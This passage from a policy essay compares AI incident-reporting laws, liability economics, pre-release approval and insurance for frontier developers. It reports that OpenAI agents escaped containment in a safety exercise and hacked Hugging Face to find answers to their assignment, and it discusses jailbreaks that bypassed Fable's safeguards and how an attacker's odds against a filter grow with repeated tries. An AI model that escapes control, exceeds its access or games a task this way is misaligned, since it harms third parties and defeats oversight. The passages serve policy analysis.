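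The state reports need much less detail than the EU's. All three states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The company may send more information later, but none of the three laws requires a root-cause analysis. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, so the public will see only anonymised annual summaries. The first summaries are due by January 2027 in California, January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois.

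### Fines and whistleblowers

The EU can impose by far the largest fines. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. SB 53 caps the penalty for each violation at $1 million, and only California's attorney general can sue for it.

In all three states, the main civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has little revenue must still report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't face these penalties if it fails to.

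The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, will require large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new supervisory office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. It can also write further reporting rules, so the state can demand more detail without a new statute. Illinois will also require disclosure statements and fees.

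SB 53 protects "covered employees" who report safety concerns. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates.

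Other employees in California have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* similarly protects covered employees, and amends the state's general whistleblower law to protect any employee who reports a violation of the Act in good faith. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections of its own, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the bloc's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

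### Plans that companies write themselves

These laws mostly bind a company to a plan it has written itself. SB 53 lists the topics the plan must cover but does not set a maximum level of risk or require any particular test. If a company promises to have outsiders test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, then skips the test, it breaks the law. A company that promises only to "consider" outside testing would be much harder to accuse of a violation. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to keep these promises vague.

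A company can also weaken its plan without anyone's permission, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. However, the laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company cannot knowingly describe a dangerous model as safe.

There is a case for leaving this much to companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for future policy. Like other management-based rules, SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, but it also gives government bodies a role in verifying their claims. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with laws passed in three states and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

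The EU's rules, as written, give companies less discretion. The Code also lets a company define its own levels of acceptable risk, but Article 55 separately requires the company to reduce systemic risks. The Commission could therefore act against a company whose plan was inadequate, even if the company had followed it. New York's law is slightly stricter than California's because it requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic.

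Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 1 January 2028, an auditor with no financial interest in the company must examine unredacted documents and report any material departures from the law's transparency requirements, which include the duty to follow the framework. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks compliance, not whether the framework is good enough, so a company that faithfully followed a weak framework could pass.

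## The case for preventive duties in law

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes already has a reason to prevent it. Anyone who wants the law to require prevention must therefore explain why that reason is too weak. For digital technology, lawmakers long thought it was strong enough. According to *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024), legislators since the 1990s have generally held digital services liable only once someone has broken the law, and not for failing to anticipate harm. The EU AI Act and the three American state laws depart from that approach.

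The legislatures that passed those laws support the change, as do legal scholars such as Coglianese and Crum, who favour management-based rules for general-purpose models. Among economists, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find reasons to keep AI out of the most dangerous sectors for a time. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, favour compulsory testing.

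The standard framework for comparing regulation with liability comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), which appeared in a journal in 1984, he compares them on four points:

- whether companies or the authorities know more about the risk
- whether a company could pay for all the harm it might cause
- whether anyone would sue it
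- how much each system costs to run

Shavell, writing about accidents in general, concludes that neither liability nor direct regulation is always better. He argues that liability should mainly control the activities behind typical accidents, while activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation. Much of the argument about AI is over which group it belongs to.

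### A precaution the company won't take

Suppose a precaution costs an AI company $8 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $2 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. On average, it prevents $20 million of harm a year (1% of $2 billion), so society is $12 million a year better off after subtracting the cost of the precaution.

The company has $500 million in assets and a 60% chance of being held liable if the disaster happens. It can't pay more than it owns, so the precaution reduces its expected payments by only 1% × 60% × $500 million, or $3 million a year. It would spend $8 million to save $3 million, so it doesn't take the precaution, even if its managers fully understand the danger.

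*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives the general formula. The socially optimal level of care minimises *x + p(x)h*, where *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident and *h* is the harm. A company with assets *y* and a probability *q* of being sued instead minimises *x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*, where *min(h, y)* is the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller. The two formulas match only if a lawsuit is certain and the company can pay in full.

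Economists call a company that can't pay in full *judgment-proof*. In the example, the company's limited assets matter more than its chance of escaping liability. If it could pay the whole $2 billion, the precaution would save it $12 million a year even with a 60% chance of liability, so it would take the precaution. If liability were certain but the company still had only $500 million, the precaution would save it $5 million a year, and the company still wouldn't take it.

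Courts can't solve this by awarding higher damages. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that when some injurers escape liability, courts can restore the incentive to take care by making the others pay proportionately more. Here that would mean damages of about $3.3 billion ($2 billion divided by 0.6), but a company with $500 million can't pay even the original $2 billion.

The same gap appears on a smaller scale with everyday failures. Kretschmer and colleagues favour liability over the AI Act's approach, but they acknowledge that collecting new data and retraining a model can be worthwhile for society and still cost the company more than it gains. After the geriatric clinic closed, the triage company would have to decide whether to bear that cost.

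If a regulator ordered the $8 million precaution and the company obeyed, the order would secure the $12 million gain however little the company owned. But the company would save $5 million a year by ignoring the order, because it would avoid the $8 million cost and add only $3 million in expected liability. A single fine of $1 million, the maximum under California's SB 53, would be too small to deter it.

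### When the regulator orders the wrong precaution

Now suppose the regulator doesn't know about the $8 million precaution and orders one that costs $30 million and prevents the same $20 million of harm a year. Society is then $10 million worse off than with no rule. The mistake may be hard to notice, because disasters become rarer and the rule seems to be working.

In Shavell's model, the main weakness of regulation is the regulator's lack of knowledge. Each company knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only how the risk varies across the industry, so it sets one standard to suit the average company. If it orders every company to take the $8 million precaution, a company whose worst failure would cost $400 million spends $8 million to prevent $4 million of harm. A company that could cause $10 billion of harm should probably spend much more than $8 million, but the rule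 doesn't require it to.

Kretschmer and colleagues found a real case of this problem in the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, which required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Nobody can confirm that data are free of errors without already knowing the facts the data are supposed to record. The final Act requires data to be complete and free of errors only "to the best extent possible".

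Management-based rules let a company choose its own precautions, which reduces the danger of wasteful spending on them. The company will not choose a $30 million precaution when an $8 million one works as well, but it might prefer a $1 million paperwork exercise that achieves nothing.

Shavell usually favors using regulation and liability together. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would under regulation alone, because the fear of lawsuits leads riskier companies to exceed it. This spares safer companies some needless expense. But if companies have too few assets or victims seldom sue, liability won't lead companies to do more than the standard requires. Liability alone would be best if every company could pay in full for the harm it caused and would certainly be sued.

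### How far the framework favours regulating AI

A developer knows its own model far better than an official does, which usually favours liability over regulation. But Shavell also considers a case in which the regulator knows something that companies don't about a danger common to all of them. Companies that underestimate the danger take too little care, even when they could pay for all the harm, and a stricter standard can correct this.

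Incident reports could give an AI regulator this kind of knowledge. Suppose five companies sell triage software built on the same general-purpose model, and each sees two or three strange rankings of elderly patients. Each company might attribute its cases to chance. An authority that received all the reports could spot the pattern and warn every hospital. Lawsuits might eventually reveal the pattern, but only after patients had been harmed, and companies often settle confidentially.

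Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that frontier developers underinvest in safety research because the company that does the research bears the upfront cost while its rivals share the benefit. Competition for market share makes this worse. A disaster at one company could also ruin the whole industry's reputation, as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes compulsory insurance as the remedy, but the same problems support legal duties to test models and report failures.

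The severity of the judgment-proof problem depends on the company and the harm. Google could pay for a $2 billion disaster, but a start-up that sells hiring software probably couldn't. No company could pay for a pandemic that killed millions of people. The prospect of paying damages therefore gives large companies a good incentive to prevent ordinary harms, but it is a poor incentive for small companies, and for companies of any size to prevent catastrophes.

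Victims are unlikely to sue if they can't tell what happened to them. When a driverless car hits a pedestrian, the harm is obvious, but a job applicant wrongly rejected by a program may never find out. Suppose the program does this to 5,000 people and costs each of them $3,000 in wages. The total harm is $15 million, but if a lawsuit costs $20,000, no one has a reason to sue alone. The applicants could share the cost of a joint lawsuit, but someone would first have to notice the pattern. If the law required testing before release, the tests could reveal the problem even if no applicant suspected it.

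Even when victims know they have been harmed, they may be unable to prove the cause. Imagine that 100 patients deteriorate after triage software gives them a low ranking, and that 60 would have deteriorated anyway. The software harmed 40 people, but each of the 100 has only a 40% chance of being one of them. Many courts require a victim to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so all 100 patients could lose and the company could pay nothing.

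Preventive duties can make liability work better. Suppose logs made it certain that a court would identify the company responsible for the $2 billion disaster. For a company with $1 billion in assets, the precaution would then save $10 million a year instead of $6 million, so the company would spend the $8 million without anyone ordering it to. The company with $500 million would save only $5 million, so better logs alone wouldn't change its decision.

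Liability is often cheaper to run than regulation because courts spend money on a case only after something has gone wrong, whereas inspectors must also check companies that would never have hurt anyone. Shavell (2012) shows this in a simple model for negligence law, under which careless injurers pay. Courts can therefore also afford to examine a company's conduct in more detail than inspectors do.

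This is a good reason not to inspect thousands of low-risk AI systems. It is a weaker argument against inspecting frontier developers, because there are few of them and preventing one disaster could save enough to pay for many years of inspections. Lawsuits are also expensive once they begin. Shavell's 2008 article cites estimates that legal and other costs come to at least a dollar for every dollar a victim receives.

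### Harm that nobody can undo

Compensation can't bring back a patient who has died, and a developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Waiting before making an irreversible decision has value because new information may show that the decision would have been a mistake.

Acemoglu and Lensman build this idea into a model of an economy with many sectors. Each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster but might cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, some sectors that adopted the new technology can't switch back and keep suffering the damage. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up AI language models even after it became clear that the models harmed students' learning.

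At first nobody knows whether the technology is dangerous, but each year without a disaster lowers the probability that it is. A sector should adopt it once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, which depends on the chance of a disaster, the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and the damage that would follow. The sectors with the smallest expected loss should therefore adopt it first.

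To illustrate their model, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that a new technology is dangerous and, if it is, an average of 20 years before disaster occurs. They also assume that half the sectors that adopt the technology cannot switch back, and that the damage is one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year.

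In this model, if the technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster progress justifies slower adoption, partly because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster progress also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay loses little by comparison. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster progress justifies faster adoption instead.

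These figures are not a timetable for adoption. In the slower-growth case, following them would keep every sector from adopting the new technology for roughly the first 18 years, partly because it starts out no better than the old one. Acemoglu and Lensman say the true values are hugely uncertain.

Companies in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation, for instance, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but the regulator would need to know the damage in each one in detail. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a simpler policy that lets low-damage sectors adopt freely and keeps the technology out of high-damage sectors until the risk has fallen.

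Acemoglu and Lensman see their results as a foundation for the AI Act's approach of regulating by intended use. Their results only loosely match the Act, which allows companies to sell high-risk systems immediately if the systems meet its requirements. Their basic model also leaves out safety work that could make the technology less dangerous. They accept that faster adoption can become the better choice if regulation can prevent misuse. On that view, effective preventive duties could be an alternative to delaying adoption.

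Their model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed regardless of how many sectors use the technology. Guerreiro and colleagues quote an opposing view from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said that the only appropriate way to deal with the risks is to "ship product and learn". They also cite a 2024 model by the economist Joshua Gans, in which learning from use can justify faster adoption, as long as society can reverse it.

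### When developers and society disagree about the risk

A developer may also take too little care because it sincerely thinks the risk is small. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that even AI pioneers disagree about the risk. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about AI's dangers, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have dismissed such fears as overblown.

Liability can fail to induce the company to take the $8 million precaution even if it has ample assets and is certain to be held liable for the full $2 billion. If the managers believe that the precaution cuts the yearly risk by only 0.2 percentage points instead of 1, they expect it to save just $4 million, so they don't buy it.

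Guerreiro and colleagues prove a general version of this point. In their model, one developer sells an algorithm to the public over two periods. Making the developer pay for all harm to others produces the best outcome if the developer agrees with society about the risk, but not if the developer is more optimistic. A tax set in advance could correct for the optimism only if the regulator knew what the developer believed. If the regulator asked, the developer could lower its tax by pretending to be more worried than it was.

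Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator require a trial with a limited number of users when the risk is uncertain enough, and then use the results to decide whether to allow a wider release. When there is little uncertainty, the developer can release the algorithm to the public without a trial. Developers sometimes run such trials voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic, which in April 2026 restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks first. In the paper's theoretical model, developers also run voluntary trials, but they include too many users because they ignore most of the harm to other people.

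The result depends on the assumptions that the regulator can withdraw the algorithm after the trial and that running a trial has no fixed cost. The model also evaluates every outcome using society's beliefs about the risk, which the regulator shares. If the optimistic developer is right, a compulsory trial only delays a useful product.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo, 2023), an earlier version of the same paper, concluded instead that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough to produce the best outcome. When tests were cheap, compulsory testing combined with liability came close, even if the law limited how much developers had to pay. The 2026 version combines compulsory testing with regulatory approval instead of liability.

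## The case for requiring approval before release

Developers of frontier models don't need permission to release them in the EU or California, but they have to write a safety plan, report on each model, and report serious incidents. Supporters of approval think incident reports come too late for the gravest risks, because a report filed 15 days after a model has helped someone spread a pathogen won't contain the epidemic. They want developers to satisfy an authority that a model is safe before anyone outside the company can use it.

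### Who has to prove what

The usual comparison is with medicines. In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees that the evidence shows it is safe and effective. The company runs and pays for the trials. If the results are unclear, the drug stays off the market, and the FDA doesn't have to prove that it is harmful.

Suppose a developer tests whether its new model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and two groups of experts disagree about the results. Under SB 53, the developer can publish a summary of the tests and release the model, as long as it follows its own safety plan. An approval law would block the release until the developer had resolved the disagreement.

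An authority that can block a model's release will let through fewer dangerous models, but it will also delay more safe ones. If a three-month review costs society $1 billion in delayed benefits, and the disaster it might prevent would cost $500 billion, the reviews break even if they prevent one such disaster in every 500 releases. Much of the disagreement about approval is about how often reviews would prevent a disaster, and nobody has the data to settle it.

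Approval can be stricter for some products than for others. The FDA demands clinical evidence for a pacemaker, but the maker of a powered wheelchair usually has to show only that the wheelchair is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. An AI regulator could likewise examine a new kind of model in full and let minor updates rely on the earlier approval. It would then have to decide which updates are minor, and that is hard because further training can give a model abilities that nobody planned.

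By the spring of 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, had suggested vetting new AI models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026).

### What a safety case would contain

A developer could apply for approval with a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms in the 1990s, after the 1988 Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. The operator has to explain how people on that platform could die and why its precautions are good enough, and can't run the platform until the regulator accepts the case.

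The safety case for a general-purpose model might start from the claim that offering it on the company's own website won't materially raise the risk of a biological attack. The company could argue that the model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, and present trials in which novices using the model did no better than novices using a search engine. If the model has that knowledge, the company has to argue that its safeguards will keep attackers from getting it.

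If a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, someone who can try 100 different wordings has about a 63% chance of getting at least one past it, assuming the attempts are independent. If the company closes an account after five blocked requests, the chance falls to about 5%. The company must then show that an attacker can't open more accounts. It should also state in the safety case what would make the case invalid, such as someone stealing the weights.

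A safety case requires the company to explain why the filter's test results justify release, while a checklist would only require it to confirm that it had tested the filter. A reviewer can then look for weak steps in the company's reasoning, but can still miss a danger that the company left out.

Anthropic (2026) proposes something similar in a framework for legislation. The largest developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, explaining what their models can do, how that could lead to catastrophe, what precautions they have taken and how much risk remains. Outsiders should be able to follow most of the reasoning, and an independent evaluator would read the unredacted version and publish a review. But a company wouldn't have to wait for that review before releasing a new model.

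### Proposals in Congress and from OpenAI

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and weights. A company that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

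The bill contains no safety criteria that models must meet before release, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes it as keeping models off the market until they meet such criteria. The department would test models for behaviour such as deceiving their operators, then send the developer a report on the risks. A company that cooperated fully could release its model even if the report found serious risks.

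The bill could still lead to a real approval requirement, because within 360 days of enactment the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including licensing requirements. The programme the bill creates would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, welcomes the bill as an institutional foundation for governing AI.

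The bill's ban applies only when a developer gives people outside the company access to a model, so it would not prevent failures that happen earlier. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes one such failure, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to look for answers to their assignment.

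Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar cited that attack when they announced a bill that covers development as well. They say the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. No safety case could exempt a system from that ban. Other advanced development would pause until a new federal regulator, which MeriTalk describes as a cabinet-level agency, had rules and a process for reviewing models. The ban's scope would depend heavily on how courts read "broad range", because some models already on sale arguably fit the description.

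OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed the limits on 30 November 2026, arguing that even a perfectly aligned AI might be impossible to control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

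Their proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, as drug approval does, but it would have rival companies agree on the limits. Unless a government enforced the agreement, a company could abandon it when a competitor pulled ahead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to think the need is urgent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* quotes him as writing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed "for much longer".

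### American practice in 2026

Within hours of taking office in January 2025, President Trump rescinded an order that required frontier developers to share safety test results with the government (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*). On 2 June 2026, he signed a new order that asks these developers for access to the models themselves.

Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), security agencies must develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises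 mandatory licensing.

An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Lawfare reports that the White House called off signing it after phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The most prominent public complaint was that the order would slow American companies in the race with China. Some critics also feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement.

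Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department acted against two models that were already in use. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a few trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, even those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

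Anthropic then found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. It trained a new filter anyway, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

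The department's legal authority was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department's letter applied to foreigners of every nationality but cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China. Export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but only if the company releases the technology itself, and someone who asks Fable a question never sees its weights or code.

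The department could reply that foreign companies can use a model's answers to train a copy. The essay argues that this reply is weak because the same rules exempt finished software from this kind of control, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct its source code. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The administration cleared a wider launch on about 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). When CNBC asked, a White House official denied giving approvals, in a story that ChinaTechNews republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). In August the administration finished its voluntary framework but decided not to publish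 it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers.

### Objections to approval

To approve models before release, regulators need a test they can apply. Just Security, which supports compulsory review, concedes that a drug has a fixed formula, whereas a model behaves differently after further training, under malicious prompts or when connected to other software. Experts also dispute the tests for biological weapons risks. Just Security therefore proposes starting with cyberattacks, because testers can see whether a model exploits a vulnerability.

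The Fable episode suggests that this isn't enough. Everyone could see what the model had done, but that didn't settle whether the model was dangerous enough to withdraw. Anthropic says that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It is drafting a score with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score would be based on how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would presumably score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same.

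Some supporters of approval would answer that developers should not release a model if nobody can tell whether it is safe. That rule is reasonable for a model that might help start a pandemic, but applying it to every model would amount to a ban. A regulator could instead begin with the kind of limited trial Guerreiro and colleagues propose.

Approval may also protect the largest companies from competition. If an application costs $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while one with $50 million spends 40%. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a legal power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance.

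Anthropic's framework would exempt smaller companies, even those with dangerous models. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no such exemption and explicitly covers open-source releases. A full approval requirement would be especially hard on developers who publish their weights, because their safety cases couldn't rely on filters or account closures.

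Keeping the rules secret gives large companies a further advantage. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies invited to the White House agreed to the framework, while much of the industry still doesn't know which models it covers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. Publishing the rules would remove this advantage, but it wouldn't make an application cheaper.

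Officials may not know enough to judge a model's safety. Requiring approval makes their job easier because the developer has to supply the evidence, but they still have to check it and notice what is missing. Anthropic admits that a mature group of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist, and suggests licensing them, funding them publicly and assigning them to developers at random so that companies can't pick the most lenient. The government already has some experts, but they help only if the officials who make the decision consult them. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which restricted the model.

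The events of 2026 have also made some supporters of oversight wary of the form it took. Transformer agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it calls the shutdown "arbitrary" and suspects that it was punishment for Anthropic's attempt to restrict military uses of Claude. The Center for American Progress accepts that the export controls may have been legitimate, but points out that under secret rules an administration could give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other.

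A statute could address much of this. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the rules apply to them.

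One option Anthropic offers lawmakers would make the agency go to court before it could block a model. Another would let it act only on listed grounds, such as a missing evaluation or a finding by the developer or an independent evaluator that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. In an emergency the agency could act first, and the restriction would lapse if a court didn't uphold it.

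If the agency had to go to court, the government would again bear much of the burden of proof, and a dangerous model could stay on sale during the case except in emergencies. A law modelled on drug approval could also require the agency to publish its criteria, give written reasons and allow appeals, but the model would stay off the market until the developer won.

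## The case for relying on liability and insurance

An approval law requires officials to judge a model before it has harmed anyone. Supporters of liability would leave that judgement to the developer, who knows the model best, and make the developer pay if the judgement is wrong. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) argues that liability deals directly with the main problem, which is that companies create risks for other people when they train and deploy frontier models.

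Liability can also deal with harms that no lawmaker foresaw. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, for example, fell outside SB 53's "loss of control" category. A court doesn't need such a category to ask whether OpenAI took reasonable care and what the attack cost Hugging Face, much as it would if a builder had cut through a cable.

Preventive duties cost companies money even when their products are safe, whereas liability makes them pay damages only if they harm someone. Suppose 1,000 companies each spend $200,000 a year on compliance and only ten would otherwise have hurt anyone. The other 990 spend $198 million a year without preventing any harm, though nobody can identify them in advance.

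Under *negligence*, a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care and the failure harmed someone. Under *strict liability*, it pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under *product liability*, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product, often without the victim having to prove carelessness.

Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* favours strict liability for frontier AI. American law already applies strict liability to people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger. Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) makes a similar argument about the OpenAI attacks. In a negligence case, the court has to decide which precautions the developer should have taken, and if the technology is new, nobody may know. Strict liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developer.

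### Damages for disasters that haven't happened

Even strict liability doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem. Weil writes in the magazine Noema that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the developer and exhaust its insurance, the developer has no financial reason to care how much worse it gets.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes a form of punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. Courts would impose them after smaller accidents linked to a risk of catastrophe. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly the cost of the harm they expect to cause.

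Suppose a company's agents have a 10% chance each year of escaping and doing $10 million of damage, and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The catastrophe accounts for $100 million a year of expected harm. If the company can pay at most $10 billion, its expected liability for the catastrophe is only $1 million a year, and no court could collect the other $99 million. Weil's approach would collect that $99 million a year through punitive damages for the small escapes. These happen once every ten years on average, so the company would pay $990 million in punitive damages for each one. A precaution that halved both risks would then save the company about $50 million a year instead of $1 million.

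The company could save almost as much by halving only the small escapes, perhaps with an alarm that stops clumsy agents but not clever ones. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that companies might do this, and would make the damages depend heavily on how far preventing that kind of accident also reduces the risk of catastrophe.

A jury would also have to estimate the chance of the catastrophe, with no record of past catastrophes to consult. If the chance is really 0.001%, the right award is $99 million. American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. The $990 million award is also 99 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional.

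A post on the website of LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, acknowledges that the proposal can't work if a catastrophe comes without smaller accidents first. The post also notes that no lawsuit can make a company pay for its rivals' accidents, even when its progress led them to hurry and take less care.

### How an insurer could regulate

Many companies couldn't pay $990 million in punitive damages. Weil would therefore also require liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

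An insurer examines a company's tests, security and logs to estimate how likely accidents are before setting a premium. Premiums set this way could change the decision of the judgment-proof company that refused to buy the $8 million precaution. With $2 billion of cover, the precaution would cut the insurer's expected payments by $12 million a year. If the premium fell by the same amount, the company would save money by buying the precaution.

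The insurer can also write the precaution into the contract, or refuse cover unless an outsider tests each model before release. If the law makes insurance compulsory and no other insurer offers easier terms, these conditions work much like legal duties. The insurer can inspect the company while the policy runs and refuse to pay if the company broke the terms.

But insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Insurers limit it by making the company pay part of each loss. Trout's 2025 article on frontier AI finds that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to reduce it outweigh the moral hazard, which they don't always do. Trout cites critics who describe insurers that set premiums too low to win customers, or that encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information.

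Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Customers can punish a company for a faulty product by buying from a rival, but people who lose electricity in an AI cyberattack can't. Insurance also works best when liability doesn't depend on fault, or when the law makes a single company responsible.

Trout would like one specialised insurer to cover the few major developers, so that they couldn't shop around for the weakest conditions. Ideally it would be a *mutual*, owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then have a reason to watch the others, because it would share their losses. Trout doubts that this will happen by itself, since ordinary policies typically exclude such catastrophes. The law would have to require cover for them and stop a developer from insuring itself through a company it owns.

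### The nuclear precedent

The American nuclear industry has a system of this kind. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes copying its main features for frontier developers. Liability would be strict, fall on the developer alone, and be capped to keep premiums affordable. Trout doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers any more careful. The rules would cover events that caused catastrophic losses and near misses that easily could have.

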